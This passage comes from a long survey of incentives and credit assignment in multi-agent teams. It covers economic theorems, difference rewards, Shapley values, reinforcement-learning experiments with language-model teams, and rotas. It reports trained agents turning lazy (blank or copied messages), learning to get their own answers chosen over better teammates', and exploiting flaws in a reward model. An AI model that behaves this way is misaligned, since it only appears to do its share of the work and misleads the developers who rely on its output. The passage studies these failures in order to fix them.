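The proof depends on no one knowing who caused a drop in output. Legros found that if the output rules out even one agent as the cause, a balanced rule can achieve full efficiency by fining all the others and giving the money to that agent.

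Suppose two agents each choose whether to work, and working reduces an agent's payoff by 1. Output is 2.5 if both work, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they share output equally and the other agent works, an agent gets 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 by working and 0.5 by not working. Legros shows that in a case like this, no balanced rule makes both agents work unless they produce at least 3 together.

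Now suppose output is still 1 if only the second agent works, but 0.9 if only the first does. The rule can give everything to the second agent when output is 1 and to the first when output is 0.9. An agent that shirks alone then gets nothing, so both prefer to work for 0.25. Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, prove that full efficiency is possible in almost all partnerships with a finite number of actions, because exact ties between outputs are rare. In practice, the outputs must differ by more than the measurement error.

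Teams of software agents often have an easier solution. In the three-step project that Huang and colleagues studied, every agent could see who had claimed which step, so a rule could have rewarded the claims directly. The theorem is more relevant to aspects of work that logs record poorly, such as how carefully an agent checked a document.

Legros and Matthews identify another exception, where output depends only on the smallest contribution. Suppose two agents produce twice the smaller of their efforts, with costs of a²/2 as before. The efficient effort is again 1 each. With equal shares, each agent's payment equals the smaller effort, so if one chooses 1, the other's best choice is also 1. The theorem does not apply because extra effort from one agent alone adds nothing. But every lower level of matched effort is also an equilibrium. If one agent chooses 0.3, for example, the other has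 no reason to choose more.

A project in which every step is mandatory has the same structure, so Holmstrom's theorem does not imply that it will fail. A balanced rule can make every agent willing to do its part if the payments cover the costs.

Measuring more outputs can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for a balanced and efficient rule that also limits what agents can lose. If each agent has one kind of effort, the number of separate output measures must exceed n/(n − 1), so a team of two needs three measures and a larger team needs two. If each of three agents can vary both its speed and its care, the team needs four. The result holds for almost all production processes, but not when the measures repeat one another.

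When output is partly random, different kinds of shirking may change the odds of different outcomes, so the outcome again gives some evidence of who shirked. In *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet review the conditions under which this evidence is enough. They also describe a case where it is not enough, in which two agents repeatedly choose to work or shirk, and high and low output are both possible whatever they do. Every equilibrium then falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the agents are. A developer who records only whether a project passed or failed may therefore have too little information to design a good rule.

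Legros and Matthews also show that a partnership can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally shirks on purpose. In the original example, suppose the first agent chooses 0 instead of 1 in a random 1% of rounds, while the second always chooses 1. Output can then fall below 1 only if the second agent shirks, so the rule can fine that agent and pay the fine to the first. For outputs of 1 or more, the first agent receives (x − 1)²/2, which exactly covers its cost, and the second receives the rest.

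Without the fine, the second agent could gain up to 0.25 by working less. Because the first agent is idle in only 1% of rounds, the fine has to be about 24 to deter this, or twelve times the efficient output. The second agent must be able to pay the fine, although it never does in equilibrium. The team loses only 0.5% of its surplus. Learning agents probably would not find this equilibrium, because the first agent earns the same from every level of effort and so has no incentive to idle in the required 1% of rounds.

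Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when the outcome is bad. If the agents dislike risk, this contract can achieve efficiency in more cases than any other balanced rule. A standard reinforcement learner maximises its average reward, so the risk alone would not deter it from shirking.

### The difference reward

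A developer who can simulate or rerun a project can estimate what each agent added. The difference reward is the team's result minus what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

D_i = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, d_i).

Here G is the team's result, a is the list of all agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and d_i is the default. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a version of this the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles how much the result would change if the agent had never existed.

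Agent i's action does not affect the second term, so any change in that action changes D_i and G by the same amount. The agent therefore cannot raise its own reward at the team's expense. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this is true whatever the default.

In the two-agent example, each agent's difference reward is its own effort, so both choose an effort of 1 and the payments add up to the output. This does not contradict Holmstrom's theorem, because the rule uses each agent's contribution and not only the total.

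Tumer and Wolpert are mainly concerned with learning. If every agent receives the team's whole result as its reward, their interests already coincide, but each agent can barely detect its own effect. Suppose 100 agents each randomly add 0 or 1 to a total. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the choices of the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. After 50 trials of each action, the standard error of the agent's estimate of its own effect is still about 1, as large as the effect. The difference reward removes all of this noise here, because the others' contributions cancel. When the agents' contributions interact, some noise remains.

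Tumer and Wolpert also define a variant that subtracts the expected result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result for one default action. It is usually easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

Agents that learn better can still have reasons to avoid work. The difference reward subtracts a term that the agent cannot influence, which leaves its best choice unchanged, so it creates the same incentives as giving every agent the whole result. In the volunteer's dilemma, each agent already enjoys the full benefit, so the job would stay undone just as often with difference rewards.

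The difference reward does help when agents compete for a better job. In the earlier example with jobs worth 4 and 1, two agents that split a job's value both choose the better one. If one agent is enough for either job, a second agent on the better job adds nothing, so its difference reward is zero. It does better to move to the other job and receive 1. The team then produces 5 instead of 4.

### The Shapley value

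The difference reward counts what each agent adds when all the others are already present. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the team could assemble. If v(S) is the value that a group S can produce, agent i's credit in a team N of n agents is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include agent i. The last bracket is what the agent adds when it joins S, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before it.

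*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of language models, because the credits add up to the team's total result, agents with equal effects get equal credit, and an agent with no effect gets none. An agent that makes the result worse can get negative credit.

Yang and colleagues propose finding what a smaller group would have achieved by replaying the recorded conversation up to the first turn of a missing agent. The remaining agents would then continue, with a fixed baseline, such as no reply, replacing the missing one. An exact calculation may need a value for every possible group, which means 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments.

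Yang and colleagues also argue that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit. That is true of the difference reward but not of the Shapley value, which divides the credit equally between two perfect substitutes. In the example with jobs worth 4 and 1, two agents on the better job would get 2 each, so neither would move to the job worth 1.

In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) compare these rules for agents choosing among jobs whose value depends on who takes them. An assignment is stable if no agent gains by switching jobs.

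| Rule | Credits add up to the result | A stable assignment always exists | The best assignment is always stable | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes | No | No | Very easy |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Often infeasible for large teams |
| Difference reward, with absence as the default | Not always | Yes | Yes | Two values per agent |

Equal shares coincide with the Shapley value when a job's value depends only on how many agents take it, so in that case a stable assignment always exists. With the difference reward, the best assignment is stable, but worse ones may be stable too.

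Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also prove that only the Shapley value and its weighted versions guarantee both that credits add up to the team's result and that a stable assignment exists whatever jobs the agents can choose from. The weights let a designer favour some agents over others.

### A project with one expensive step

A project is worth 12, but only if a team of three completes all three steps. The steps cost the agents that do them 1, 1 and 6. The total cost is 8, so completing the project leaves a surplus of 4.

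No group of one or two agents can produce anything, so whichever agent joins last adds the whole 12. Each agent is last in two of the six possible orders, which gives it a Shapley value of 4. The third agent would still lose 2 by doing its step, so it refuses and the project fails.

Removing any one agent would reduce the result from 12 to 0, so each agent's difference reward is 12. Each of the three now gains by working if it expects the other two to work. But the rewards total 36, three times what the project produces.

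A third rule covers each agent's cost and divides the surplus of 4 equally. The payments are 1 + 4/3, 1 + 4/3 and 6 + 4/3, or 7/3, 7/3 and 22/3, which add up to 12. If the project fails, there is nothing to divide, so nobody is paid.

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Left after costs | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
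| Difference reward | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Left after costs | 11 | 11 | 6 | 28 |
| Cost plus equal surplus | 7/3 | 7/3 | 22/3 | 12 |
| Left after costs | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

The Shapley value correctly gives the third agent the same credit for value as the other two, because all three steps are equally necessary. But accurate credit for value does not by itself compensate an agent for a heavier burden, so measuring contributions more precisely may not stop agents from avoiding a step.

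Applying the Shapley value to the surplus of 4, which is net of costs, instead of the value of 12 changes the payments. Each agent then receives 4/3 plus its cost, as in the third rule. A weighted Shapley value with weights of 7, 7 and 22 gives the same payments.

The third rule has another advantage if the agents can choose their steps. With the Shapley value, a cheap step leaves an agent with 3 and the expensive one leaves it with −2. Difference rewards make the expensive step worth taking, but a cheap one leaves the agent with 11 instead of 6, so it may wait for someone else to take the expensive step. The third rule covers the cost of the step, so every step leaves the agent with 4/3 and it has no reason to wait for a better one.

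The surplus need not be split equally. Any division of the 12 that gives the agents more than 1, 1 and 6 respectively would make them willing to work, and the best division may depend on what they could earn elsewhere.

The rule also requires the designer to know the agents' costs. If the third agent says that its step costs 8 instead of 6, the apparent surplus falls to 2 and its payment rises from 22/3 to 26/3. It gains 4/3 by exaggerating, and the other two agents receive less. Auctions are one way to find out what agents would actually accept.

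### When payments have to balance

A developer who trains agents in a simulation can easily provide rewards that total 36, because they are just numbers that the training algorithm uses. Their size relative to the costs still matters. If the developer divided the difference rewards by three, each agent would get 4, and the third agent would again do better by refusing.

Some trained agents have no private costs. If their only reward is the project's value minus all its costs, every agent gains 4 when the project succeeds, whichever step it takes. The agents must still learn which actions produced the result. Costs such as the apples an agent gives up while it cleans the river matter only if its own reward counts them separately.

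Points promised in a prompt are also free to create, but money and computing time are not. If the project earns $12 and the operator owes each agent's owner $12, the operator needs another $24 to pay them, even though the project's surplus is only $4.

Changing the default in the difference reward can eliminate these payments. If the default is to complete the step, each agent receives 0 when the project succeeds, and an agent that refuses alone receives −12. The gap between working and refusing is still 12, so the incentives are the same. But when the project succeeds, the agents bear costs of 1, 1 and 6 and receive nothing in return. This may be acceptable for simulated agents that cannot leave, but owners of separate agents would withdraw them.

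For separate owners, the rule therefore has to leave every participant at least as well off as it would be outside the team. The payments must also come from what the team produces, unless someone else contributes. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that if payments have to equal output only on average, some rule can always support the efficient actions and keep every agent willing to take part, as long as the project does not lose money overall. Someone then has to cover the difference when payments exceed output. A platform that runs many projects could keep a reserve for this, while a few owners sharing a single project would have to supply the money themselves.

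## Experiments with credit assignment in training

When every agent trains on one shared reward and has no individual penalties, no agent gains by leaving work to the others. Some still become lazy agents, and much of the experimental research on credit assignment is aimed at preventing this.

### How a shared reward produces a lazy agent

If a capable teammate completes the job anyway, the reward arrives whether an agent helped or stood idle, so training reinforces idleness too.

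Over enough runs, the agent should still learn that helping brings slightly more reward. But if the teammate succeeds in 80% of runs alone and 85% with help, detecting the difference takes about 900 runs with help and 900 without, according to the sample-size formula given earlier for testing remedies. The teammate is also learning during those runs, so its success rate changes for reasons unrelated to the agent.

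A weak agent's attempts to learn can also hurt the team. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of two footballers whose training reward is the number of goals their team scores. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might close the gap.

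Unlike a free-rider, this agent would benefit from its own work as much as anyone. It has simply not learned how to be useful, and a clearer learning signal might be enough to teach it.

Sunehag and colleagues had each agent's network estimate the value of its own actions. Training adjusts the networks until the sum of their estimates predicts the team's reward. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than training the agents independently or having one network control both. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) instead uses a central network to estimate how the team would have done if one agent had acted differently while the others acted the same. An agent's credit is the value of its action minus the average value of the actions it might have taken. In a StarCraft combat task, this improved both training speed and final performance over similar methods. The method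 is harder to apply to language models because their actions are whole messages, and there are too many possible messages to list.

### What better credit can change

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that subtracting a term the agent cannot influence leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Many of these methods, including the difference reward, subtract such a term, so they can help only by reducing noise. In the paper's experiments, teams of nine trained with a signal of this kind learned faster than those trained with the shared reward, and tolerated twice the learning rate. In teams of three, no signal was clearly better.

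Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system uses pushes learning in a worse direction. Suppose the system picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. When both agents are right, the first adds nothing but still earns an average reward of 0.8. It therefore learns to get itself chosen, even over a better teammate.

### Lazy agents in a reasoning team

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in a two-agent system for solving maths problems. A planner decides what to do next and a reasoner carries out the steps. They take turns, so a poor message from one becomes the other's starting point. One might expect this to discourage laziness.

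ReMA, an existing training method, gives every turn the same credit for the final answer. After training with it, the reasoner often sent blank messages or copied the planner. In one run, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner replied with a blank message, then reported the planner's answer.

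To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its prediction of the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages influenced its predictions, but during training the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Prompts that told the reasoner never to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

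Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the training objective, which divides each run's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much, and lazy runs tend to be short. They argue that the division also favours short runs that fail, but their formula implies the opposite, because a short failure also gets a larger penalty per turn. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the two effects should roughly cancel, so the division may explain less than they suggest.

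The paper's own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. The first is for messages that influence what comes next. To measure that influence, the software compares the probability of the next message with and without the earlier one in view, then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning. This requires extra passes through the model but doesn't require generating new text. The second reward is for discarding earlier work when it has become misleading. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

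| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 45.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, prompted only | 30.6% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 42.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 48.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With ReMA, the team did worse than a single agent at every size. The two main changes, removing the division and adding the influence reward, both seem to matter. On olympiad problems, the 7B team scored 52.3% with the full method, 47.9% with the division kept, and 45.3% without the influence reward.

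However, a misleading message also changes what comes next, so influence alone doesn't show that a message was useful. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes useful messages from misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model score every turn, but training collapsed within about 30 steps, probably because the agents had learned to exploit flaws in the scores.

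### Replacing a message and rerunning the rest

A more direct way to value a message is to replace it and see how the final reward changes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that this is possible when a text record contains everything that later agents read. Their method, C3, returns to the point before a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. The comparison is no longer exact if later agents depend on something the software cannot restore, such as an outside system.

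In a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four reruns of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 fresh reruns. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-rerun rankings. When a network predicted the values instead, the correlation was 0.29.

C3 also produced teams that scored higher on MATH500, averaging 82.8% over five training runs per method, against 74.5% for teams in which every message got the same credit. Both kinds of team scored 93.4% on easy school problems. The reruns required no extra computation here, because every method had a budget of eight completed runs per problem. Eight separate runs of two agents take 16 messages, while C3 needed 10, because it wrote two plans and four solutions to each.

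Credit is harder to measure in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's message hardly affected the result in the longest chain, though the noise also roughly doubled from two agents to ten. By their figures, each half would need about 65 reruns per alternative, instead of two, for the signal to match the noise. Factors other than length also matter, since a four-turn workflow reached 0.46 and a three-agent chain only 0.16.

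*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes an agent's contribution instead of replacing it, and its gains vary across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues object that removal measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of what it wrote. However, a developer trying to find a lazy agent may want to measure the value of having it there.

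*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward with Shapley credit for each agent and a separate reward for using tools well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) rates this as the most principled of the credit approaches it covers. It notes that a common method based only on shared rewards does not directly address free-riding.

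### Estimating credit without new evaluations

Reruns take a lot of time or money if evaluating each result requires something like a trial with a real robot. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra evaluations by fitting a formula to the rewards from ordinary runs. In the simplest version, the formula gives each agent's action a number and adds the numbers to predict the team's reward. The later agents then respond to alternative actions by an earlier agent, and the formula estimates the resulting reward. An agent therefore gets credit for its own action and for its effect on the agents after it.

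In an artificial choice task, the benefit of COSAC depended on team size. With two agents, it fell short of the best possible reward by 0.125 on a normalised scale, slightly more than the 0.116 for training on the shared reward. With ten agents, COSAC fell short by 0.102 and training on the shared reward by 0.125. C3 did worst at every team size because its reruns used up a fixed budget of evaluations and left it with fewer updates.

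Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions. With a reward for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with shared credit. When the reward was for individual correct answers instead, the averages were closer, at 0.76 and 0.74, and COSAC's final reward was slightly lower.

In a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, only the final program earned a reward. COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.87 to 0.95, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 61%. But one of the ten tasks accounts for 81% of this gain, and COSAC and the method it was compared with reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. The evidence that COSAC speeds up learning is therefore suggestive at best (p = 0.051), and there is little sign that it produces a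 better final team.

COSAC still has to generate text, and the coding experiment used four continuations per agent in each run. Each continuation takes three more messages after the first agent's message, two after the second's and one after the third's, so a run of four messages needs 24 extra. Running unit tests takes little compute compared with generating that much text, so the method makes more sense where evaluation is slow or requires people.

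### Credit for written skills

Developers can also improve a team without changing any weights. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each of two agents a library of written instructions, called skills. Their method, GRSE, runs every question four times with the same libraries, and another language model compares the runs to decide which agent's instructions to revise.

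In one example, the second agent answered "not mentioned" in three of the four runs. It succeeded in the other run because the first agent had used a better search query. Comparing the runs therefore led to a new search skill for the first agent, although the error had appeared in the second agent's answer. GRSE relies on this natural variation between runs and does not remove or replace anything. If both agents behave differently in the successful run, the comparison alone does not show which difference mattered.

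With Qwen3.8-27B agents, GRSE scored 83.7 on questions that require combining several documents. It beat MASkills, an earlier method that judges each run separately, which scored 80.6, but fell short of a single model that revised its own answers, which scored 84.1. With Gemma 4 agents, GRSE beat MASkills by only 0.5 points.

GRSE and MASkills differed most clearly when Ma and colleagues planted bad advice in the libraries. GRSE correctly rated all five helpful or harmful skills, and the team's score rose from 60.6 to 66.9, about what it achieved with the helpful skills alone. MASkills rated two of the five wrongly, and the score fell to 58.4. MASkills kept raising its rating of one harmful skill, apparently because the skill was present when the team succeeded. A lazy agent earns undeserved credit in the same way. The test used only one run per method. During training, agents used 1.6 to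 2.9 times as many tokens with GRSE as with MASkills.

### Sharing rewards within subgroups

Sharing rewards among fewer agents also reduces noise. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Cleanup and gave each agent the average reward of its team. The agents earned more in two teams of three or three teams of two than in one team of six, and they earned very little without sharing. When all six shared rewards, four usually cleaned while two picked apples. With smaller teams, two cleaned and four picked, which was more productive.

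Stronger incentives cannot explain this. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to clean, and its work produces three apples that the six agents split equally. Without reward sharing, the cleaner loses 0.5. A team of two breaks even, a team of three gains 0.5 in total and a team of six gains 2, so full sharing gives the strongest reason to clean. But full sharing also makes each agent's reward depend equally on all six agents, so the effect of its own actions is harder to detect. Radke and colleagues likewise attribute the result to agents learning roles more easily in small teams.

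Small teams can still free-ride on each other. With three teams of two, one team typically only picked apples while the other two each supplied a cleaner.

Radke and colleagues also had 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that helps its partner loses c, and the partner gains b. When teammates share rewards, helping a partner whose team is unknown is in an agent's interest if the chance that the partner is a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With five teams of six, that chance was 20%. At c = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is 67%, and agents learned to help only teammates. At b = 5, the threshold is 33%, which is still higher than 20%, but agents learned to help everyone. Sharing rewards within teams can therefore produce more cooperation than expected from the incentives alone.

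Agents can also learn how much of their reward to share. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) gave each of six Cleanup agents a second learner. Every 96 episodes, this learner adjusted how much of the agent's reward to keep, share with a partner or share with everyone. Agents drew from each shared pool in proportion to their sharing rates, so the total reward stayed the same.

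Suppose a picker earns 100 apples, its partner cleans and earns none, and both share at a rate of 50%. The picker ends with 75 apples and the cleaner with 25. If the cleaner raises its rate to 100%, it ends with 33 and the picker with 67. The cleaner has no earnings to lose by sharing more, and it gets a larger part of the pool.

Agents that started with full sharing and adjusted their sharing rates earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents with fixed sharing within pairs earned slightly more still, but their earnings were less equal. When Tilbury and Radke trained new agents with the learned rates from the start, the new agents earned slightly more in total than the fixed pairs, and their earnings were much more equal. Finding those rates took a full training run of 340 million steps, and training the new agents took another.

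### Unwilling agents and untried tasks

Most of the language-model teams in these experiments share one goal, and their members have no individual disincentive to work. Better credit assignment can help such agents learn to be useful, but it would do little for an agent that knows how to do a job and doesn't find it worth doing, as in the earlier project with one burdensome step.

When agents have separate rewards, how credit is divided can determine whether they work at all. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tests this in a cooking game where one agent supplies ingredients and the other places them. When both agents received credit for a placement, they learned to cooperate. When only the placing agent received credit, cooperation disappeared and the score fell by more than 65 points, to 0.4. The same change would make no difference to agents trained on a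 single team reward. This experiment and those in Cleanup are therefore closer to task avoidance than the maths and coding experiments.

Credit assignment also requires data about a task, which agents produce only by trying it. If an agent takes the unattractive step in 1% of runs, a batch of eight runs has an 8% chance of including it. C3 draws its alternatives from the agent's current behaviour, so they would seldom include the step either. The simplest version of COSAC gives a value of zero to any action missing from the data, but this is a default of the fitting method, not evidence about the action. If the step is mandatory, every run without it fails and earns the same reward, so comparing those runs can't show which agent should have done it.

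A language model that reads failed runs may identify what is missing. GRSE starts with empty libraries and can propose a new skill even when all four runs in a group earned the same reward. In one test, leaving out these equal-reward groups lowered the average score by 0.5 points. Agents that learn only from rewards can't identify what is missing this way, so a developer may have to require them to do the task at least some of the time.

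## Quotas and rotation

A quota makes agents do their share of unattractive work regardless of what they have learned to prefer, so training runs include the neglected task often enough for agents to learn from it. A quota can also settle in advance who should act, so agents don't wait for one another. But someone has to decide how much work the team needs, check that agents do it and respond when they don't.

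### Forms of quota

An individual minimum suits a team with many small jobs of the same kind, such as reviewing documents, because each agent can choose when to do its share. The minimums have to add up to the work required. If the jobs differ, agents will meet their minimums with the least unpleasant ones, and the most unpleasant may not get done.

A cap on attractive work helps when agents compete for the better job but would take the worse one rather than do nothing. In the earlier example with jobs worth 4 and 1, if only one of the two agents may take the better job, the other takes the worse job and earns 1 instead of 0, and the team completes both. But if the worse job has a negative net reward, an agent that has reached its cap will stay idle.

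Drawing lots works for one-off jobs and for teams whose members keep changing, because nobody has to keep a record of past turns. It is fair on average but can be unfair over a short period. If three agents draw lots for one bad job in each of three projects, there is only a 22% chance that each does it once.

Rotation suits a job that comes up regularly in a stable team whose members can all do it. The agents need only an agreed order and a shared count of rounds, and they share the burden equally over each full cycle. Because they know when their turns are coming, they can prepare, but they can also leave the team just beforehand.

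### A rota for the three-step project

In the condition where all three of Huang and colleagues' runs failed, one step earned 5 points and the other two earned 1 each, although every step took 4 units of time. The researchers did not try a rota, but its effect on earnings is easy to calculate.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total points | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
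| Agent B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Agent C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Under the rota, each agent earns 7 points in 12 units of time, or 0.58 per unit, compared with 0.25 for a bad step alone. If agent A took the good step every time, it would earn 15 points and the others 3 each. The total is 21 either way, so the rota changes only who gets the points.

The earnings are equal only after a full cycle. If the team stops after two projects, A and B have 6 points each and C has 2.

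### Why an agent may skip its turn

Agreeing to a rota does not make a bad step more attractive when an agent's turn comes to do it. Suppose the agents could earn 0.5 points per unit of time elsewhere, so that doing any step means giving up 2 points. The good step leaves an agent 3 points ahead, and a bad one leaves it 1 point behind. A full cycle of one good step and two bad ones gives each agent a net gain of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so joining the rota is worthwhile overall.

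Agent C has to do two bad steps before its good one. If an agent that skips a turn loses its place in the rota, and C values each project at δ times the one before, keeping its turns is worth

−1 − δ + 3δ²

to C, which is positive only if δ is above about 0.77. The threshold is the same if the rota repeats indefinitely, since every agent faces two bad steps after each good one. An agent with δ = 0.9 would therefore keep its turn. But if there is also a 20% chance after each project that the agent leaves or the team breaks up, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it does better to skip.

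A known end date makes this worse. If the team will do only three projects, agent A can take the good step in the first and then leave, avoiding the 2-point loss from its remaining turns. The developer could prevent this by withholding slightly more than 2 of A's 5 points until A finishes its turns, or more if A discounts the future. This calculation leaves out any benefit an agent gets from the project's success, which would give it another reason to stay.

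### Rotating cleaners in Cleanup

The best evidence on what a rota can achieve in Cleanup comes from *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026). One language model wrote programs for teams of ten agents, and a second revised the first one's instructions and tools to raise a chosen score. The programs gave some agents permanent cleaning duty when the score was the team's total return, but most rotated the duty when it was the return of the worst-off agent.

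In the best rotating program, three agents cleaned at a time and the roles shifted every 50 steps. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, so each agent cleaned in 6 of the 20 turns. An agent lost 1 point each time it used the cleaning beam. The table gives averages over two runs of each kind, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| | Fixed cleaners | Rotating cleaners |
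|---|---|---|
| Team's return per step | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Average return per agent | 320 | 316 |
| Return of the worst-off agent | −211 | 290 |
| Equality | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The worst-off agent scored −182 in the best run without rotation and 296 in the best run with it. Gallego attributes the improvement to rotation alone, but the programs also differed in other ways, such as how many agents cleaned at a time. Still, rotation is probably the main reason, because a permanent cleaner loses reward each time it uses the beam and has little time to eat.

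With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs, aiming for fairness seems to lower the team's return more, from 3.12 to an average of 2.57 over two runs, but only one of those runs used a rota. Its best program scored 2.93, a loss of about 6%. In the other run, all the agents cleaned together once waste passed 22% and went back to eating when it fell below 8%. Judging by the average, this team earned only about 2.2 per step, though its worst-off agent got 200 points, compared with 154 under the rota.

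A single program controlled all ten agents, so none of them could have skipped a turn. Gallego therefore describes the result as joint optimisation, not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The experiment shows what a team gains if its members keep to a rota, but it is not evidence that selfish learners would do so.

The length of a turn could matter a great deal for learners that discount the future. At the 1% discount per step that Hughes and colleagues used, an apple 50 steps away counts for about 61% of one eaten now. If an agent did its six 50-step turns in one stretch of 300 steps, the first apple afterwards would count for about 5%. Short turns are therefore easier to sustain, but they make agents spend more time walking between the river and the orchard.

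### Who does the job without a rota

When a team asks for volunteers, the same members may do the unrewarding work each time. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied tasks that help an organisation but do little for the careers of those who do them. At one university, 3,271 academics received an email asking them to join a faculty senate committee. Only 3.7% volunteered, including 7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men.

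The researchers then reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each person earned $1. If someone did, the volunteer earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. Groups found a volunteer in 84% of rounds, though the rate fell from 88% in the first five rounds to 80% in the last five. Most volunteers waited until the last two seconds. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

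This gap disappeared in single-sex groups, where men and women both volunteered about 2.7 times. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the difference came mainly from a shared belief that women would volunteer, rather than from women caring more about the group. Teams of different language models could develop a similar pattern if some models learn to predict that others will do the work. Claude's growing share of the cleaning in Guo and colleagues' mixed team may be an example.

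Asking a particular person was effective but did not spread the burden evenly. In another version, an outsider saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. Members who were asked volunteered 65.5% of the time and the others 14%, and the group's success rate rose to 93.5%. But the outsiders asked women more often, and women agreed 76% of the time and men 51%. A coordinating agent that learns which teammates say yes could overload them in the same way.

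With a rota, each member would have earned $1.25 in one of every three rounds and $2 in the other two, averaging $1.75 per round instead of the actual $1.63. Participants could not have arranged one because they were anonymous and the groups changed every round. Babcock and colleagues suggest turn-taking or random assignment for people with similar skills, but they did not test either.

Other experiments indicate when people take turns voluntarily. Riyanto and Roy (2019) had groups of three play repeated public goods games without communication, in which only some members needed to contribute each round. Perfect turn-taking occurred only when everyone had the same costs, and it was rare when taking turns conflicted with efficiency. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied pairs in which both players wanted to take an opportunity but the pair did best if only one took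 it. Players tended to take turns if the opportunity's value to each of them varied little, as with mundane tasks. If its value varied a lot, each player took it only when it was valuable enough.

Turns can also be flexible. In *Taking turns*, Leo (2017) studied pairs with a regular task whose burden on each person changed from day to day. The pairs took turns but sometimes swapped, which was surprisingly efficient even compared with what payments could achieve.

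### Rationing claims that a job is costly

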